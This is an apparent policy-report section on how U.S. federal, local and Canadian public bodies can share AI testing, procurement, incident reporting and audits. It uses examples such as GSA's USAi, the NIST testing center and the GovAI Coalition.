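### What agencies can share

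| Work | What a shared body can supply | What each agency must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Tests of security, general abilities and known weaknesses | Test the system on its own past cases |
| Monitoring tools | Software that records versions, errors and overrides in a common format | Read the alerts and decide whether to suspend the system |
| Contract terms | Standard wording on logs, updates and testing | Choose intervention points for its own decisions |
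| Contract negotiation | Specialists who know the main vendors | Say what the program needs and enforce the terms |
| Reviewer training | Lessons on automation bias and how LLMs fail | Give practice with its own rules and its own system's errors |
| Incident reports | A register of faults by product and version | Find the people affected and reopen their cases |
| Case-level review | Extra staff from offices that apply the same rules | Read the file and make the decision |

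Incident reports would take little effort to share and could reveal faults that no single agency can detect. Suppose 20 agencies use the same LLM, each checks 300 summaries a month, and three omissions per sample is normal. After an update, each agency finds five. That is below the benefits agency's limit of eight, and each agency could attribute its result to chance. Together they have found 100 omissions instead of the expected 60, which is very unlikely to be chance. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a voluntary program to track AI flaws, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

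Case-level review is the hardest kind of oversight to share. An expert in unemployment claims may not notice a mistake in a disability claim, and a borrowed reviewer also needs legal authority to decide the case. Two counties that run the same state program could still lend each other caseworkers in a busy month.

### Central purchasing and testing

GSA launched its USAi platform in August 2025 so that federal employees could try LLMs from several companies before their agencies bought any. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026) that agencies can read GSA's evaluations of the models and follow the telemetry, an automatic record of how the system is used. MeriTalk reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year.

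USAi was free until about September 2026, but agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). In May, Whitman was still working out how large a team GSA would need to support USAi. GSA says part of the original team came from the Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists.

In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said GSA handles the "boring" work of buying and testing so that agencies can start using AI quickly. Otherwise, he argues, agencies keep "solving the same problems over and over and over again". He is right about much of the security work, because FedRAMP, the government's shared security review for cloud services, already lets many agencies rely on one set of checks. GSA's *AI in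 Action* (2025) describes a plan to review AI products faster and without requiring an agency sponsor.

Shared testing does not replace testing for a particular use. An LLM that does well in GSA's tests could still omit important facts found in the benefits agency's files, and USAi's evaluations of general-purpose models would not cover the agency's fraud score.

GSA also negotiates government-wide prices through a program called OneGov. Robles (2026) reported in *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* that the program's savings had passed $1.6 billion by August. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that one new agreement covers ChatGPT through 2028 and charges by consumption.

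These figures measure uptake and savings, not oversight. Better evidence would be how many faults GSA's tests found and how many agencies changed their plans as a result. Even the product's basic value is uncertain. Whitman said "fundamentally, we don't know" when asked about the return from giving every employee a chatbot.

### The federal council and testing center

The Chief AI Officer Council could share such findings among agencies. Under M-25-21, OMB chairs the council, whose tasks include developing shared templates and technical resources. Its members include the chief AI officers of the large agencies, and the chair can add others. Small agencies therefore have no automatic seat, though they may need the templates most. The memo's provisions on the council give it no staff or budget, and the council will end in April 2030 unless OMB extends it.

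The people on the council also change often. Greg Barbaccia, OMB's federal chief information officer and chief AI officer, was due to leave at the end of August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) already covers 27 former chief AI officers.

M-25-21 also requires agencies to share custom-developed AI code with one another, including models they procured. One exception is code that a contract prevents them from sharing. If an agency doesn't negotiate the right to share its code, another agency may have to pay for the same work again.

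Shared guidance does little if agencies lack the people to carry it out. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI policies required of agencies.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a part of NIST that tests advanced models. It has more technical expertise than the council. Under a partnership with GSA, CAISSI is to help select benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The two bodies also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, which could help an agency that has never designed a test.

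The center is small for such a task. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, or less than $2,800 for each of the 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 federal inventory. A pending bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

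The center's leadership has also been unstable. One director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, which agencies would need to see to use its test results. Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

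In October, Scale, one of the center's partners, released a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Those risks are a sensible priority for a national testing center, but a chemistry benchmark doesn't show whether a model can read a payslip correctly. In July, NIST introduced a platform that grades models in selected areas on data that only it provides (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). The same method would suit a shared test of benefits casework, because vendors could not tune their products to questions they had not seen.

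### Local governments and the GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition grew from about 50 public agencies in November 2023 to more than 900 by April 2026 (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). Members share policies, contract templates and vendors' fact sheets. San José chairs the board of eight public agencies that runs the coalition (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*).

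Volunteers do much of the coalition's work, according to San Jose Spotlight's *San Jose wants to spin off AI policy initiative*. In April, the city council approved turning the coalition into an independent nonprofit, which could hire dedicated staff and seek foundation funding. The City of San José's rules let vendors join most activities but not those that may involve procurement. The new nonprofit would need similar rules for donors with a stake in AI companies.

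The GovAI Coalition reports that by August 2025 its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, which other governments may be able to use, and shared over 50 examples of AI in government. These totals do not establish whether members buy safer systems.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the fact sheets, based on an analysis of 39 completed sheets and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Governments wanted the sheets to help them assess risk, while vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer needs. The coalition's review mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, not whether it is accurate.

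Kuehnert and colleagues still think the sheets are useful for starting a conversation with a vendor. A county could ask for the test results behind an accuracy claim, then share the answer with other members. If the coalition hired even two or three technical reviewers, they could check the claims about the most widely used products once for all members.

### Canada's outside reviewers

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments bring in outside expertise for one system at a time. For systems at impact level II or III, a department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. At level IV it must consult at least two. The experts can come from another government body, a university, a nonprofit or a contractor. A department can also meet the requirement by publishing the system's specifications in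 a peer-reviewed journal.

A review by outside specialists before launch lets a department without its own specialists borrow some for a few weeks, and a published review can help the next department that buys a similar product. But the department chooses the reviewer, and may prefer one who is unlikely to object. The review also describes the system as it was before launch, so a vendor's later update can make it out of date. There is little public evidence on how often these reviews have led departments to change or stop a system.

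### When sharing helps and when it adds risk

Sharing saves the most when agencies buy the same model. Suppose 20 agencies each spend 200 hours a year retesting the same LLM, or 4,000 hours in total. If half of this testing does not depend on local rules, a central team could do that half once, in 100 hours. Each agency would still spend 100 hours on the rest, so the total would fall to 2,100 hours. The central team would also see and learn from many more failures than any one agency's staff.

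A joint buyer also has more bargaining power. A vendor can walk away from one county more easily than from GSA, which oversees more than $116 billion in products and services. Even so, GSA narrowed its AI clause after companies objected. Central negotiators are useful for terms that every buyer needs, such as access to logs, but they may trade away a term that matters greatly to only one agency.

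Local differences limit what the central tests can cover. Langevin distinguishes the risks, which vary between a hospital and a benefits office, from the procedures for managing them, which could be much more alike. Agencies could therefore use the same impact assessment form and sampling method but set their own limits for acceptable errors.

Relying on one tester also means that one mistake can affect every agency. Suppose each test has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault in a model. If 20 agencies test the model separately, about four will miss the fault. If they all rely on one central test, there is a 20% chance that all 20 will miss it. The average number of agencies that miss the fault is the same, but all of them missing it is much more likely with a central test. If three teams test the model independently and share their results, the chance that all three miss the fault falls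 below 1%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but the lower risk is a good reason to pool results from several testers instead of relying on one.

A central body that promotes AI may also be reluctant to criticise it. GSA says its partnership with the testing center is meant to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". It also has a target for new USAi customers and now charges them. But USAi offers models from competing companies, so GSA can criticise one model without losing the customer. The evaluations would be easier to trust if GSA published the unfavourable ones and let its testers report separately from the staff who recruit agencies.

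Concerns about CAISI are more political. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff were recently asked by the White House to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that this could lead the center to alter or mute its findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

None of these bodies takes over the agency's legal responsibility. The benefits agency can cite a USAi evaluation in its impact assessment, but its own official still has to accept the risk and should check what GSA tested before relying on the result.

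### Checks from outside the agency

Outside bodies can examine a system without having chosen it, though each needs different access and money:

| Outside check | Access needed | Money needed |
|---|---|---|
| National auditors, such as GAO | Records from the agency and, through its contract, the vendor | Permanent technical staff who can compare many agencies |
| An agency's inspector general | Case files, override logs and staff interviews | Data specialists and experienced caseworkers for each audit |
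| Courts | A person who knows they were harmed, and evidence of how the agency decided | Lawyers and expert witnesses, often for years |
| Independent evaluators | The working system, its versions and a secret test set | A fee that does not depend on a favourable result |

The Netherlands Court of Audit, a state-funded body that checks the government's spending and operations, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that only three met all of its basic requirements. Some agencies had outsourced an algorithm without agreeing with the supplier who was responsible for what. Two years later, the auditors found that government organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the AI systems they used. The first audit identified serious faults, but it did not give every agency the staff or incentive to look for problems in its own systems.

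An inspector general's audit could examine one program in more depth. At the benefits agency, auditors might reread 300 refusals and 677 claims that the system did not flag. At 30 minutes each and $40 an hour, this would cost about $20,000, plus the cost of the specialists who design the sample and examine the system. That is cheap compared with the $1.8 million annual cost of oversight. The auditors would also need the stored summaries.

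Independent evaluators have a conflict of interest when a vendor chooses and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. This would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, though companies with the most to hide might not opt in. The proposal mainly concerns AI developers and their models. An evaluator checking the benefits agency's use of a model would also need claim files and permission to observe the caseworkers.

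Courts have the strongest powers, since they can order an agency to stop, but they usually act late, as in the four-year Tennessee case. An outside review can also give false reassurance, as the Ombudsman's review of Robodebt did in 2017.

None of these checks can replace a reviewer with the power to stop a decision, mainly because they take too long. In the staffing example, 4,704 honest claimants a year still lose their benefit after a second review, before any appeals. If an audit takes six months, another 2,352 people will be wrongly refused while the auditors work. The agency could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance to suspend flagging as soon as the error rate in the auditors' sample exceeds a set limit. But a claimant whose rent is due on Friday needs a caseworker who can release the payment before then.
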